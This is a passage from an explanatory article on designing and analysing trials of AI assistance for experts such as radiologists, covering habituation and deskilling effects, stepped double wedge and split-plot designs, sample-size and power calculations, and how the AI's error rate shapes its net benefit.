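However, these "experts" were the 115 participants who rated themselves highest, and their self-ratings mattered more than how well they did. The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers told the second group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, which may have made its advice seem more valuable. On two questions, the AI that always gave advice recommended an alternative that could not have been better than the participant's own choice, which may have irritated participants. The researchers tested both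 explanations and found no support for either, but with so few self-rated experts, the tests could have missed a moderate effect.

### Four effects instead of one

Once experts adapt, "the effect of AI" can mean several things. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares two histories at the same point in the sequence of cases. Suppose that the radiologists in the invented trial have reached their 100th X-ray, and that their average accuracy on it would depend on their history as follows:

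| First 99 X-rays | 100th X-ray | Accuracy on the 100th |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 75% |
| Without AI | With AI | 82% |
| With AI | With AI | 80.5% |
| With AI | Without AI | 73% |

The global effect compares always having the AI with never having it, which is usually what a hospital wants to know, and is 80.5 − 75 = 5.5 points. The immediate effect is the change when radiologists first get the AI, 82 − 75 = 7 points. The habituation effect compares radiologists who have had the AI all along with those seeing it for the first time, and is 80.5 − 82 = −1.5 points. The skilling effect compares radiologists who have just lost the AI with those who never had it, and is 73 − 75 = −2 points, where a negative value means deskilling.

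The first three effects are linked by an identity:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

5.5 = 7 + (−1.5)

It always holds, because the accuracy of first-time users appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels out.

The signs of the two parts can suggest what to do next. In the example, the AI helps immediately, but less with repeated use. Radiologists may have started to accept its answers without checking them, or grown tired of it and begun to ignore it. Either explanation would fit the numbers, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the experts as well. They also suggest further training, or providing the AI only for the cases where it is most likely to help.

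In the opposite pattern, an AI does harm at first but becomes useful with practice. If the immediate effect is −2 points and the habituation effect is +6, the global effect is +4. A hospital might reject this AI after a short trial, when it would do better to let radiologists practise with it on old X-rays before they use it on patients, or to make its interface easier to learn.

Measuring the immediate effect late in the trial also helps to explain why a benefit has changed. Suppose the AI adds 7 points on the first X-ray and 5.5 on the 100th. If radiologists who first use the AI on the 100th X-ray still gain 7 points, the decline comes from repeated use. If they gain only 5.5, repeated use did not cause the decline. Radiologists may have become better at reading these X-rays without help, leaving less room for the AI to improve their results.

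Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review measured whether the effect of AI changed with repeated use. In 52 trials, the researchers randomised single decisions, so the same people kept switching between working with and without the AI.

### How far off case-by-case randomisation can be

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias of such trials for yes-or-no decisions under three kinds of adaptation. In the first, growing automation bias, experts agree with the AI more often the more they have seen it. In the long run, their model becomes:

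agreement on cases with AI = unaided agreement + *b* + *β* × share of earlier cases with AI

Here *b* is the immediate change in agreement and *β* is the effect of past exposure. Exposure adds *β* if the AI appears on every case, but only *pβ* if it appears on a random share *p* of cases, so the trial then underestimates the eventual increase in agreement by (1 − *p*)*β*. With *β* = 0.2 and the AI on half of the cases, the underestimate is 10 percentage points.

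The next step is to turn agreement into accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on a share *μ* of cases, here 85%, and the missing 10 points of agreement would be spread evenly over its right and wrong answers. They would add 8.5 points of correct decisions and 1.5 points of mistakes, a net gain of 7 points. The trial therefore underestimates the benefit by 7 points:

bias = −(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β* = −0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.07

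In this model, growing automation bias raises accuracy because the AI is usually right, so experts who defer to it more adopt more correct answers than wrong ones.

The second kind of adaptation is alert fatigue, in which experts agree with the AI less after seeing it make mistakes. This is close to Raji and Liu's loss-of-trust model, and it too requires experts to learn about mistakes quickly. Only the AI's errors matter now, so *β* is −0.2 and the relevant share is 15% of the cases with AI. Agreement eventually falls by 3 points if the AI is on every case and by 1.5 points if it is on half. The trial misses a 1.5-point fall in agreement, which is worth about 1 point of accuracy:

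bias = −(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)(1 − *μ*)*β* = +0.5 × 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.2 ≈ +0.01

The third is improving calibration, in which experts learn to follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Every change in agreement now improves accuracy, so the AI's own accuracy drops out of the formula:

bias = −(1 − *p*)*β* = −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10

The table adds an immediate rise in agreement of 5 points (*b* = 0.05) to each example.

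| How experts adapt | Long-run benefit with AI on every case | Benefit the trial would report | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 17.5 points | 10.5 points | −7 points |
| Alert fatigue | 1.4 points | 2.4 points | +1 point |
| Improving calibration | 23.5 points | 13.5 points | −10 points |

A *β* of 0.2 is the strongest adaptation in Wang and Baiocchi's simulations and does not come from data on real experts. Halving it would halve each bias. The bias also builds up over time. If the weight of each past case shrinks by 10% with every new one, a trial with growing automation bias would underestimate the average benefit within the trial by 2.4 points after 10 cases per expert and by 5.8 points after 60. But a short trial would not solve this, because experts would have little time to adapt.

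Showing the AI on 80% of cases instead of half would shrink the three biases to −2.8, +0.4 and −4 points. But it would leave fewer unaided cases for comparison, so the random error would grow by about a quarter.

The formulas also assume that earlier exposure to the AI doesn't change unaided decisions. If exposure made these decisions worse, the trial would overstate the AI's benefit, just as a crossover trial with this kind of carryover would.

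### Staggered starts and withdrawals

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge. An ordinary stepped wedge trial starts everyone without the new treatment and introduces it to different groups at different times. The double version adds groups that start with the AI and lose it at different times, one group that always has it and one that never does. With four periods, there are eight groups:

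| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Start in 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Stop in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Stop in 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in 2 | AI | – | – | – |

In period 3, the "Never" and "Start in 4" groups have not used the AI, while "Always" and "Stop in 4" have used it throughout. Comparing these two pairs gives the global effect. "Start in 3" has just got the AI, so comparing it with the groups that have not used it gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with those that have used it throughout gives the habituation effect. "Stop in 3" has just lost the AI, so comparing it with the groups that have not used it gives the skilling effect. Each comparison is within one period, so practice and fatigue unrelated to the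 AI affect both sides equally.

In Wang and Baiocchi's version, each expert makes one decision per period. A trial with 120 X-rays could instead use four periods of 30, but the "immediate" effect would then be an average over a radiologist's first 30 X-rays with the AI.

The groups can differ in size, and Wang and Baiocchi derive sizes that minimise the worst-case error across the four effects. For the schedule above, their formula puts about 18% of the experts in the "Never" group, which serves as a comparison in every period, and less than 9% in "Stop in 2".

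The main drawback is that this design needs many experts. By period 4, only the "Always" and "Never" groups still contribute to the estimate of the global effect. If 24 radiologists were split equally among the groups, the estimate would compare three people with three others. Given the spread of skill assumed earlier and 30 X-rays per period, the standard error would be about 9 points, far too large to detect a benefit of 5.5 points.

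Case-by-case randomisation has the opposite problem, with much less random error but possible bias. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and compared their typical total error in estimating the average global effect, counting bias and chance together. These are the approximate numbers of experts above which the stepped double wedge had the smaller error:

| Strength of adaptation (size of *β*) | Growing automation bias | Improving calibration |
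|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 175 | Better at every size tested |
| 0.1 | 833 | 260 |
| 0.05 | 3,678 | 1,247 |

Under alert fatigue, case-by-case randomisation has little bias, and the stepped double wedge needed about 5,800 experts to estimate the global effect as well, even with the strongest adaptation. The median trial has only 89 people, so the stepped double wedge would give a worse estimate of that effect in most trials with experts. The reason to use it would be to measure the other three effects, which case-by-case randomisation can't separate without further assumptions.

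A trial with few experts could use a parallel design, which measures the global effect without this bias as long as experts in different arms don't influence one another. A final block in which both arms work without the AI would also measure the skilling effect.

### What remains when the AI is gone

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts is *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The study included only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points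 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and can't show that the AI caused the decline. It had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months, so a seasonal change or a general trend could have produced the same result. The patients may also have differed. For example, if the centres tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

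If the AI did cause the decline, a trial that randomises single cases could overestimate the AI's benefit by up to 6 points. Doctors in such a trial would still be using the AI on other patients, as these doctors were, so the trial would compare assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones that the AI had already made worse.

In the Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

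| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have been affected because they were still using the AI on other patients, and that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the AI. This is plausible, but the Norwegian study does not rule out a lasting effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

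The Norwegian study also had a fixed order and no comparison group. The less experienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first. These doctors had probably improved with practice in the meantime, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

The kind of mistakes an AI makes may affect what people learn from it. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. One group worked without AI, a second used an AI that drew few wrong boxes but missed more faces, and a third used one that found more faces but drew more wrong boxes. After 24 videos, which took most people two to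 three weeks, all three groups did another 12 without AI.

The annotators who had used the cautious AI were then slower than both other groups, mainly because of the novices among them, and found a smaller share of the faces than those who had used the generous AI. Those who had used the generous AI were about as fast as those who had never had one. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who worked with the cautious AI came to accept its incomplete work as good enough. They matched the groups on average experience but don't say they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

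Randomised experiments with laypeople give clearer evidence that AI can reduce later unaided performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 online participants. In each, one group solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked without it. The AI group then lost access without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems unaided. Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

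| Experiment | Correct after using AI | Correct without ever having it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the first is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People who were bad at fractions could pass this test with the AI, by copying its answers, but not without it. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so the group without AI kept fewer weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available and based the exclusions on those scores, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

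The AI also seemed to make people give up more easily. In the first experiment, those who had used it skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. The difference was not significant in the second experiment, at 10% and 7%, but it reappeared in the reading experiment, at 8% and 1%. People got no reward for right answers, so they had little reason to persist, whereas a doctor with a patient usually has a strong one.

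How people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They scored 65% on the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications scored 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. The groups had similar scores before the experiment, but those scores came from three easy problems, which are a crude measure of ability and motivation.

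These results could reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. The participants without AI practised during the session and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Those who copied answers missed most of that practice, so they could fall behind without getting any worse. A negative skilling effect can mean either lost skill or missed practice, because it compares people's ability with what it would have been if they had never had the AI. Missed practice probably matters more for trainees than for specialists who have already read thousands of X-rays.

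The randomised evidence comes from laypeople who used AI for minutes, and the studies that followed doctors for months had no randomised comparison group. A trial could randomly assign radiologists to work with or without an AI for several months, then have them all read the same new X-rays unaided. Repeating the test a few weeks later, with neither group using the AI in between, would show whether any difference fades.

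## How many experts and cases are needed

The 24 radiologists in the invented trial are a sample of everyone who might use the AI, and the 120 X-rays are a sample of those of future patients, so chance affects the result in two ways. Another 24 radiologists might gain more from the AI, and another 120 X-rays might include more of the kind it gets wrong. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a stated size if that effect exists, and adequate power requires both enough experts and enough cases.

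The number of decisions is a poor guide to whether a trial has enough experts and cases. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports 3,824 interpretations of tissue slides, but they came from eight pathologists who each judged 239 cases twice, once with an AI and once without. One pathologist who trusts the AI too much affects 239 assisted interpretations, and one case that misleads the AI can affect the answers of all eight pathologists. Such small panels are common. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a 2014 review, found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

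### Three sources of chance

Suppose each of the 24 radiologists reads all 120 X-rays once with the AI and once without it, and that practice and memory don't bias the comparison. The variance of the estimated effect, which is the square of its standard error, is:

variance = effect variance across experts / number of experts + effect variance across cases / number of cases + residual variance / (experts × cases)

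The first term reflects how much the AI's benefit varies between radiologists, and the second how much it varies between X-rays. The residual covers everything else, such as one radiologist's reaction to the AI on one X-ray, or a change of mind between two readings. Radiologists' skill and X-rays' difficulty don't appear in the formula, because they cancel out in a crossover on the same cases. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the same formula in different notation, along with versions for other designs.

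The example uses assumed variances of 0.0025 across radiologists, 0.04 across X-rays and 0.30 for the residual, with a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The AI's benefit then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across radiologists, so about 95% of them would have a true effect between −4 and +15 points. The standard deviation across X-rays is larger, at 20 points, partly because the AI is right on some X-rays and wrong on others. If correct advice adds 10 points on 102 X-rays and wrong advice subtracts 20 on the other 18, as in the earlier example, this alone produces a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.30² ≈ 0.011.

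With these values, the variance is:

0.0025/24 + 0.04/120 + 0.30/2,880 = 0.000104 + 0.000333 + 0.000104 ≈ 0.00054

The standard error is therefore 2.3 points, and the X-rays account for over 60% of the variance. To be significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true effect of 5.5 points is 2.36 standard errors, so the power is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 − 2.36 = −0.40. That chance is 66%, so about one such trial in three would miss the effect.

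| Radiologists | X-rays | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 120 | 2.3 points | 66% |
| 48 | 120 | 2.1 points | 75% |
| 24 | 240 | 1.8 points | 86% |
| Unlimited | 120 | 1.8 points | 85% |

Doubling the number of X-rays raises power more than doubling the number of radiologists, although both double the number of readings. With the same 120 X-rays, power could not exceed 85% however many radiologists took part. To reach 80%, the researchers could keep the 24 radiologists and use 187 X-rays, or keep the 120 X-rays and recruit about 96 radiologists. These figures use a normal approximation, and a test that accounts for uncertainty in the estimated variances would have slightly less power.

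The residual variance of 0.30 is a cautious assumption. Together with the other two variances, it implies that a radiologist would be right on one reading and wrong on the other for about 35% of X-rays, roughly as often as if the two readings were unrelated. Halving the residual variance would raise the power only to 70%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the X-rays.

If the researchers forgot that the X-rays are a sample, they would drop the second term and calculate a power of 97%, which is the power to detect an effect on these particular 120 X-rays. They would make the same mistake in the analysis if they averaged each radiologist's results and ran an ordinary t-test on the 24 differences. If the AI had no average effect across all X-rays, that test would give a significant result about 22% of the time instead of 5%. Judd and colleagues suspect that many failures to replicate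 psychology experiments come from ignoring one of the samples.

A trial with many people can still have low power if it has few cases. The median numbers in Wang and Baiocchi's review were 89 people and 28 cases. If 89 people all judged the same 28 cases with and without AI assistance, the power to detect a 5.5-point effect would be 28% under the variances assumed here. Adding more people without adding cases could not raise it above 31%.

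Repeating the trial with new radiologists but the same X-rays would not remove this uncertainty. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new cases too, and often more of them.

### The cost of a parallel trial

In a parallel trial with 12 radiologists per arm, each reading the same 120 X-rays once, skill no longer cancels out. Its standard deviation of 8 points gives a variance of 0.0064 in each arm. Assume also that luck adds 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to the variance of each reading. The variance of the estimated effect is then:

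2 × 0.0064/12 + 2 × 0.1875/(12 × 120) + 0.04/120 ≈ 0.00166

The standard error is 4.1 points and the power is 27%. If the researchers used a baseline round of 60 other X-rays to adjust for skill, about a third of the variance in skill would remain and the power would rise to 43%. Counting the full 0.1875 as luck is slightly pessimistic, since some of it reflects how hard the X-rays are, which is the same for both arms. With 0.15 instead, which is half of the residual variance assumed above, the power would be 28% without the baseline round and 47% with it.

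The parallel trial needs half as many readings as the crossed one, but this explains little of the difference. If each radiologist read 240 X-rays, to match the crossed trial, the power without a baseline round would still be only 32%. Reaching 80% power without a baseline round would take about 66 radiologists per arm if each read 240 X-rays, or about 306 per arm if each read 120. The stepped double wedge can need even more experts.

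### Analysing single decisions and whole scores

A multi-reader multi-case study is one in which several experts judge the same cases, analysed so that the results extend to other experts and other cases. For single decisions, researchers can use a mixed-effects model:

result = average + effect of AI + expert's skill + case's difficulty + expert's own response to AI + case's own response to AI + residual

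The average and the effect of AI are fixed effects, and the model estimates a single number for each. The expert and case terms are random effects, and the model estimates how much each varies in the wider population. For right-or-wrong answers, the usual version of the model predicts the log odds of a right answer.

Leaving out the case terms would bring back the false alarms. Judd and colleagues also warn against the subtler error of telling the software that each expert had a separate set of cases when they all saw the same ones. Readers who reuse published variances should check how the researchers coded the AI condition. If they used +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the reported variance of experts' responses to AI will be a quarter of the one in the formula above.

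This model doesn't work directly for the AUC. Hillis, a biostatistician who helped develop the methods for such studies, explains that a conventional model with case effects can't be fitted to a reader's overall performance score, because that score doesn't belong to any one case. The 24 radiologists would each have two AUCs, one with the AI and one without, for a total of 48.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes the standard solution, the Obuchowski–Rockette method. It models each AUC as the sum of an overall average, the effect of the condition, the reader's general ability, the reader's own response to the condition, and an error. The errors are correlated because an unusually hard set of cases lowers many readers' AUCs together. Researchers can estimate these correlations with the jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time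 and measures how the AUCs change together.

With *r* readers who each read all the cases both ways, the variance of the difference in average AUC is:

(2/*r*) × [*V* + *E* − *C*₁ + (*r* − 1)(*C*₂ − *C*₃)]

*V* measures how much readers differ in their response to the two conditions, and *E* is the error variance of a single AUC. *C*₁ is the covariance between one reader's errors in the two conditions. *C*₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors in the same condition, and *C*₃ is the covariance between two readers' errors in different conditions. As the number of readers, *r*, grows, the variance approaches 2(*C*₂ − *C*₃). This limit depends on the cases, so adding readers can't reduce it.

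Hillis and Schartz apply the method to an older study without AI, in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. The AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897. A new study with five readers that aimed to detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% power would need these numbers of patients:

| The results should extend to | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Other readers and other patients | 213 |
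| Other patients, but only these five readers | 126 |
| Other readers, but only these patients | 166 |

With eight readers, 134 patients would be enough for a study's results to generalise to other readers and patients, but with three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for such studies.

They also complain that published studies often don't state which populations the results apply to. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of AI for brain tumour pathology during surgery, compared an AI with the average of six readers and tested the difference by randomly reversing results case by case. This test accounts for chance in the choice of cases, but not in the choice of readers.

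### Sparing experts from reading everything

In a split-plot design, researchers divide both experts and cases into groups, and each group of experts judges only its own cases, with and without AI. Two radiologists who read the same X-ray tend to make similar mistakes, so another reading of it adds less information than a reading of a new X-ray.

The same variances show the benefit for the 24 radiologists. In the last two rows, they work in four groups of six.

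| Design | X-rays in total | Readings per radiologist | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the same 120 X-rays | 120 | 240 | 66% |
| Each group reads its own 60 X-rays | 240 | 120 | 71% |
| Each group reads its own 120 X-rays | 480 | 240 | 90% |

The second design has slightly more power than the first and halves the radiologists' work. However, it needs twice as many X-rays with a trustworthy right answer, a drawback that Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018) also point out in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*. Splitting is attractive when experts' time is expensive and cases are plentiful, and less so for a rare disease.

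*Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, 2012) compares designs that all use 720 readings. The baseline design has six readers in two groups, with 60 patients per group. Relative to that baseline, a design in which six readers all read the same 60 patients has an efficiency of 0.83. A design with twelve readers in four groups, with 30 patients per group, has an efficiency of 1.33, and each reader does only 60 readings.

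VIPER, the mammography study described earlier, used a split-plot design with four groups of five readers. For its low-prevalence part, Gallas gives a standard error for the AUC of 0.023 with 3,480 readings, compared with 0.041 for a fully crossed study with 8,700. Much of this improvement probably comes from the split-plot study having more cancers (80, compared with 30).

At the extreme, each case has only one reader. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers split 480 prostate scans, 30 each, and read them with and without AI four weeks apart. With the variances assumed for the X-rays, this design would give a standard error of 2.9 points, against 4.6 if all 16 had read the same 30 scans. But researchers can't compare readers' answers on the same case, and learn little about each reader. As rules of thumb, Gallas recommends at least three readers per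 case, and at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases per reader.

### Patients who share a doctor or a hospital

In working practice, each doctor usually sees different patients, and researchers often randomise doctors or whole hospitals. Patients of the same doctor form a cluster, and their results resemble one another because the doctor's skill affects all of them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With *m* patients in each cluster, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

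design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For radiologists with the spread of skill assumed above, ρ is 0.0064/0.1875 = 0.034. If each of the 24 radiologists reads X-rays from 120 different patients, the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.034 ≈ 5.1. The 2,880 readings then give as much information as one reading from each of about 570 radiologists. Adding patients can't raise that number above 24/0.034, or about 700.

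If researchers randomise hospitals, each hospital is a cluster. Even if the correlation between outcomes of patients in the same hospital is only 0.01, six hospitals cannot provide more information than 600 independent patients, however many patients they enrol. Trials that count harm to patients also need enough harmful events, which the trial in Kenya lacked.

*Measurement training and feedback system for implementation of evidence-based treatment*, the protocol for a trial of training for therapists, gives an example of such a calculation. For a planned 288 recorded sessions from 32 therapists and an assumed ρ of 0.05, it reports more than 80% power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With nine sessions per therapist, the simple formula gives a design effect of 1.4 and a power of about 58%. Even 288 independent sessions would give only 72%, so the reported power seems to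 depend on extra precision from elsewhere, perhaps from adjusting for other variables.

### Where the variances come from

The best sources are a pilot study or an earlier trial of the same kind. Hillis and Schartz accept informed guesses only for a rough first estimate. They suggest asking how much the true difference between two conditions might vary between readers. If the difference lies within a range 0.10 AUC wide for 95% of readers, such as −0.02 to 0.08, then *V* in the formula above is 0.00033.

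The earlier study has to resemble the planned trial in how strongly the errors in one reader's two AUCs are correlated. The correlation was 0.43 in the MRI study. In a study of computer-aided mammography that Obuchowski and colleagues analysed, it was 0.95, presumably because readers saw the same mammogram with and without the computer's marks. Someone who planned an AI trial from the MRI figure could greatly overestimate how much two readings by the same person differ.

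How much experts differ in skill is also a poor guide to how much they differ in their response to AI. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for psychologists, works through an experiment in which general differences between participants made up 29% of the variance and differences in their response to the experimental condition made up less than 0.1%. A crossed trial depends on the second kind of variance, which is harder to estimate.

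Small pilots estimate these variances badly. With five experts and normally distributed effects, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. If the variance across radiologists were 0.02 instead of 0.0025, the power of the crossed trial would fall from 66% to 34%. Researchers should therefore repeat the power calculation with less favourable values. When earlier papers don't report variances, researchers can use Murayama, Usami and Sakaki's method, which works from published test statistics but suits fewer designs.

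A pilot gives an even worse estimate of the effect itself. The MRI study found a difference of 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088. Hillis and Schartz advise planning for the smallest effect that would matter to patients, while considering earlier findings. A hospital might want the AI for a gain of 3 points, but the crossed trial with 24 radiologists and 120 X-rays would have only a 25% chance of detecting it.

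Some published sample-size calculations are based on something other than the effect of AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, 17 radiologists read 500 mammograms. The researchers justified the number of cases as enough to measure a single reader's AUC with a confidence interval no wider than 0.227. For the number of readers, they cited a recommendation to use at least four. Neither the precision target nor the reader minimum establishes how small a benefit from AI the study could detect.

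### Testing for whom and when AI helps

Researchers often want to know whether AI helps junior radiologists more than senior ones, or helps more on hard cases. Such a difference between two effects is called an interaction. If they split a sample into two equal and independent halves, the estimated effect in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times the sample.

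A crossed trial can have more power because both groups of radiologists read the same X-rays. If each X-ray affects the AI's benefit equally for juniors and seniors, the variance across X-rays cancels out. With 12 juniors, 12 seniors and the variances assumed above, the trial would have 48% power to detect a 5.5-point difference in benefit between the groups, and 16% power to detect a 2.75-point difference. Reaching 80% power would take about 52 radiologists in total for the larger difference and 208 for the smaller one.

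Comparing hard and easy X-rays is more difficult because the two groups contain different X-rays. With 24 radiologists, the trial would need about 545 X-rays to detect a 5.5-point difference with 80% power.

### Simulation when no formula fits

Sample-size formulas assume balanced designs and fairly simple outcomes. For more complicated trials, researchers can write a program that simulates a complete set of results from an assumed effect and assumed variances, then analyses them as they plan to analyse the real data. They repeat this thousands of times, and the share of simulated trials with a significant result is the estimated power. The program can include dropouts, uneven workloads or experts who change how they use the AI during the trial.

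*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a mixed-effects model to a pilot with 57 people and used it to simulate experiments with 100 to 500 participants. With 300, power was above 80% for both the main effects and the interactions. Bogani and colleagues also used simulation. They tested whether the effect of different kinds of AI support on accuracy depended on both an item's true category and whether the AI had classified it correctly. To detect a small three-way interaction of this kind with 82% power, they needed 340 participants, 85 in each condition.

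Ready-made calculators are easier to use but can leave out variation between cases. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of AI advice on loan applications, used G\*Power to set targets of 100 to 286 participants for different analyses. The inputs it lists include the effect size and desired power, but not the variance across loan applications. This omission matters because adding participants can't make up for having too few applications.

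### Showing that AI does no harm

Sometimes the AI's main benefit is speed, and the hospital only needs to know that accuracy doesn't fall much, so the researchers run a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they choose a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. The trial succeeds if the 95% confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Finding no statistically significant drop in accuracy isn't enough, because a small trial could easily miss a harmful one.

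The margin should be based on how much loss of accuracy patients can tolerate, not on what size of trial is feasible. With a margin of 5.5 points and an AI that makes no difference to accuracy, the crossed trial would succeed 66% of the time. But this margin would also accept an AI that reduces each radiologist's correct readings by up to 6.6 out of 120. With a margin of 3 points, the same trial would succeed only 25% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 5,000 X-rays with 24 radiologists, or about 740 with 48. At this margin, the number of radiologists is the main limit, because differences in how they respond to the AI already account for most of the permitted error.

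A non-inferiority trial needs fewer experts and cases if the new method is expected to be better than the old one. Hillis and Schartz show that a trial with a margin of 0.03 in AUC, and a new method that is truly better by 0.02, needs about the same numbers as a trial to detect a difference of 0.05. If the new method is only as good as the old one, the trial will have much less power than planned.

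Researchers can also test whether two scores differ by no more than the margin in either direction. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) uses this test to compare human readers with software that imitates them. The margin was 0.1 in the proportion of correct answers, but a pilot had found a difference of 0.053, which left room for an error of only 0.047. The researchers calculated that four readers would need about 630 cases. They used 640, and each reader judged a separate set of 160.

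## Inferring the effect of AI from the results

The earlier split of the 5.5-point gain, into a benefit from the AI's correct answers and harm from its wrong ones, assumed that the radiologists' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In practice, an X-ray that misleads the AI is often hard for radiologists too, so the results might look like this:

| X-rays | Unaided | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
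| AI right (85%) | 78% | 88% | +10 points |
| AI wrong (15%) | 58% | 38% | −20 points |
| All | 75% | 80.5% | +5.5 points |

If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of the X-rays, the net effect in percentage points is:

net effect = 10 × (1 − *e*) − 20 × *e* = 10 − 30*e*

If the AI is wrong on 15% of cases, this gives a gain of 5.5 points. If the researchers had picked X-rays on which the AI is wrong 40% of the time, the same radiologists, responding to advice in the same way, would have lost 2 points. The AI has no net effect when it is wrong on a third of the cases.

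A trial with planted errors can therefore show how much damage a wrong answer does on a given case, but its average result is a poor guide to the net effect in deployment. To predict that effect, a hospital would need the AI's real error rate on its own patients. It would also have to assume that radiologists respond to rare errors as they do to frequent ones, and to real errors as they do to planted ones. Real errors tend to occur on hard X-rays, where radiologists have fewer correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. In the table, wrong advice overturns about a third of the correct answers (20 of 58). If it did the same on X-rays chosen at random, it would lower accuracy by 26 points instead of 20. However, radiologists may spot errors more readily on easy X-rays, so the drop could be smaller than 26 points.

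Bogani and colleagues fixed the AI's error rate at 20% in their experiment with sparrow photographs. When the AI was right, participants who saw its label scored 85%, compared with 74% for those without AI. The overall scores imply that accuracy on the photographs the AI got wrong was roughly 55% with the label and 69% without it. At those rates, the label would stop helping overall once the AI was wrong on about 44% of photographs. This is a rough estimate, because each participant saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong, and the harm on those was not statistically significant.

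In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) made a finer version of this split, using data on 140 radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They measured errors on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the right answer, seeing it reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points. AI errors this large were very rare, occurring in 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 assessments in the most accurate group.

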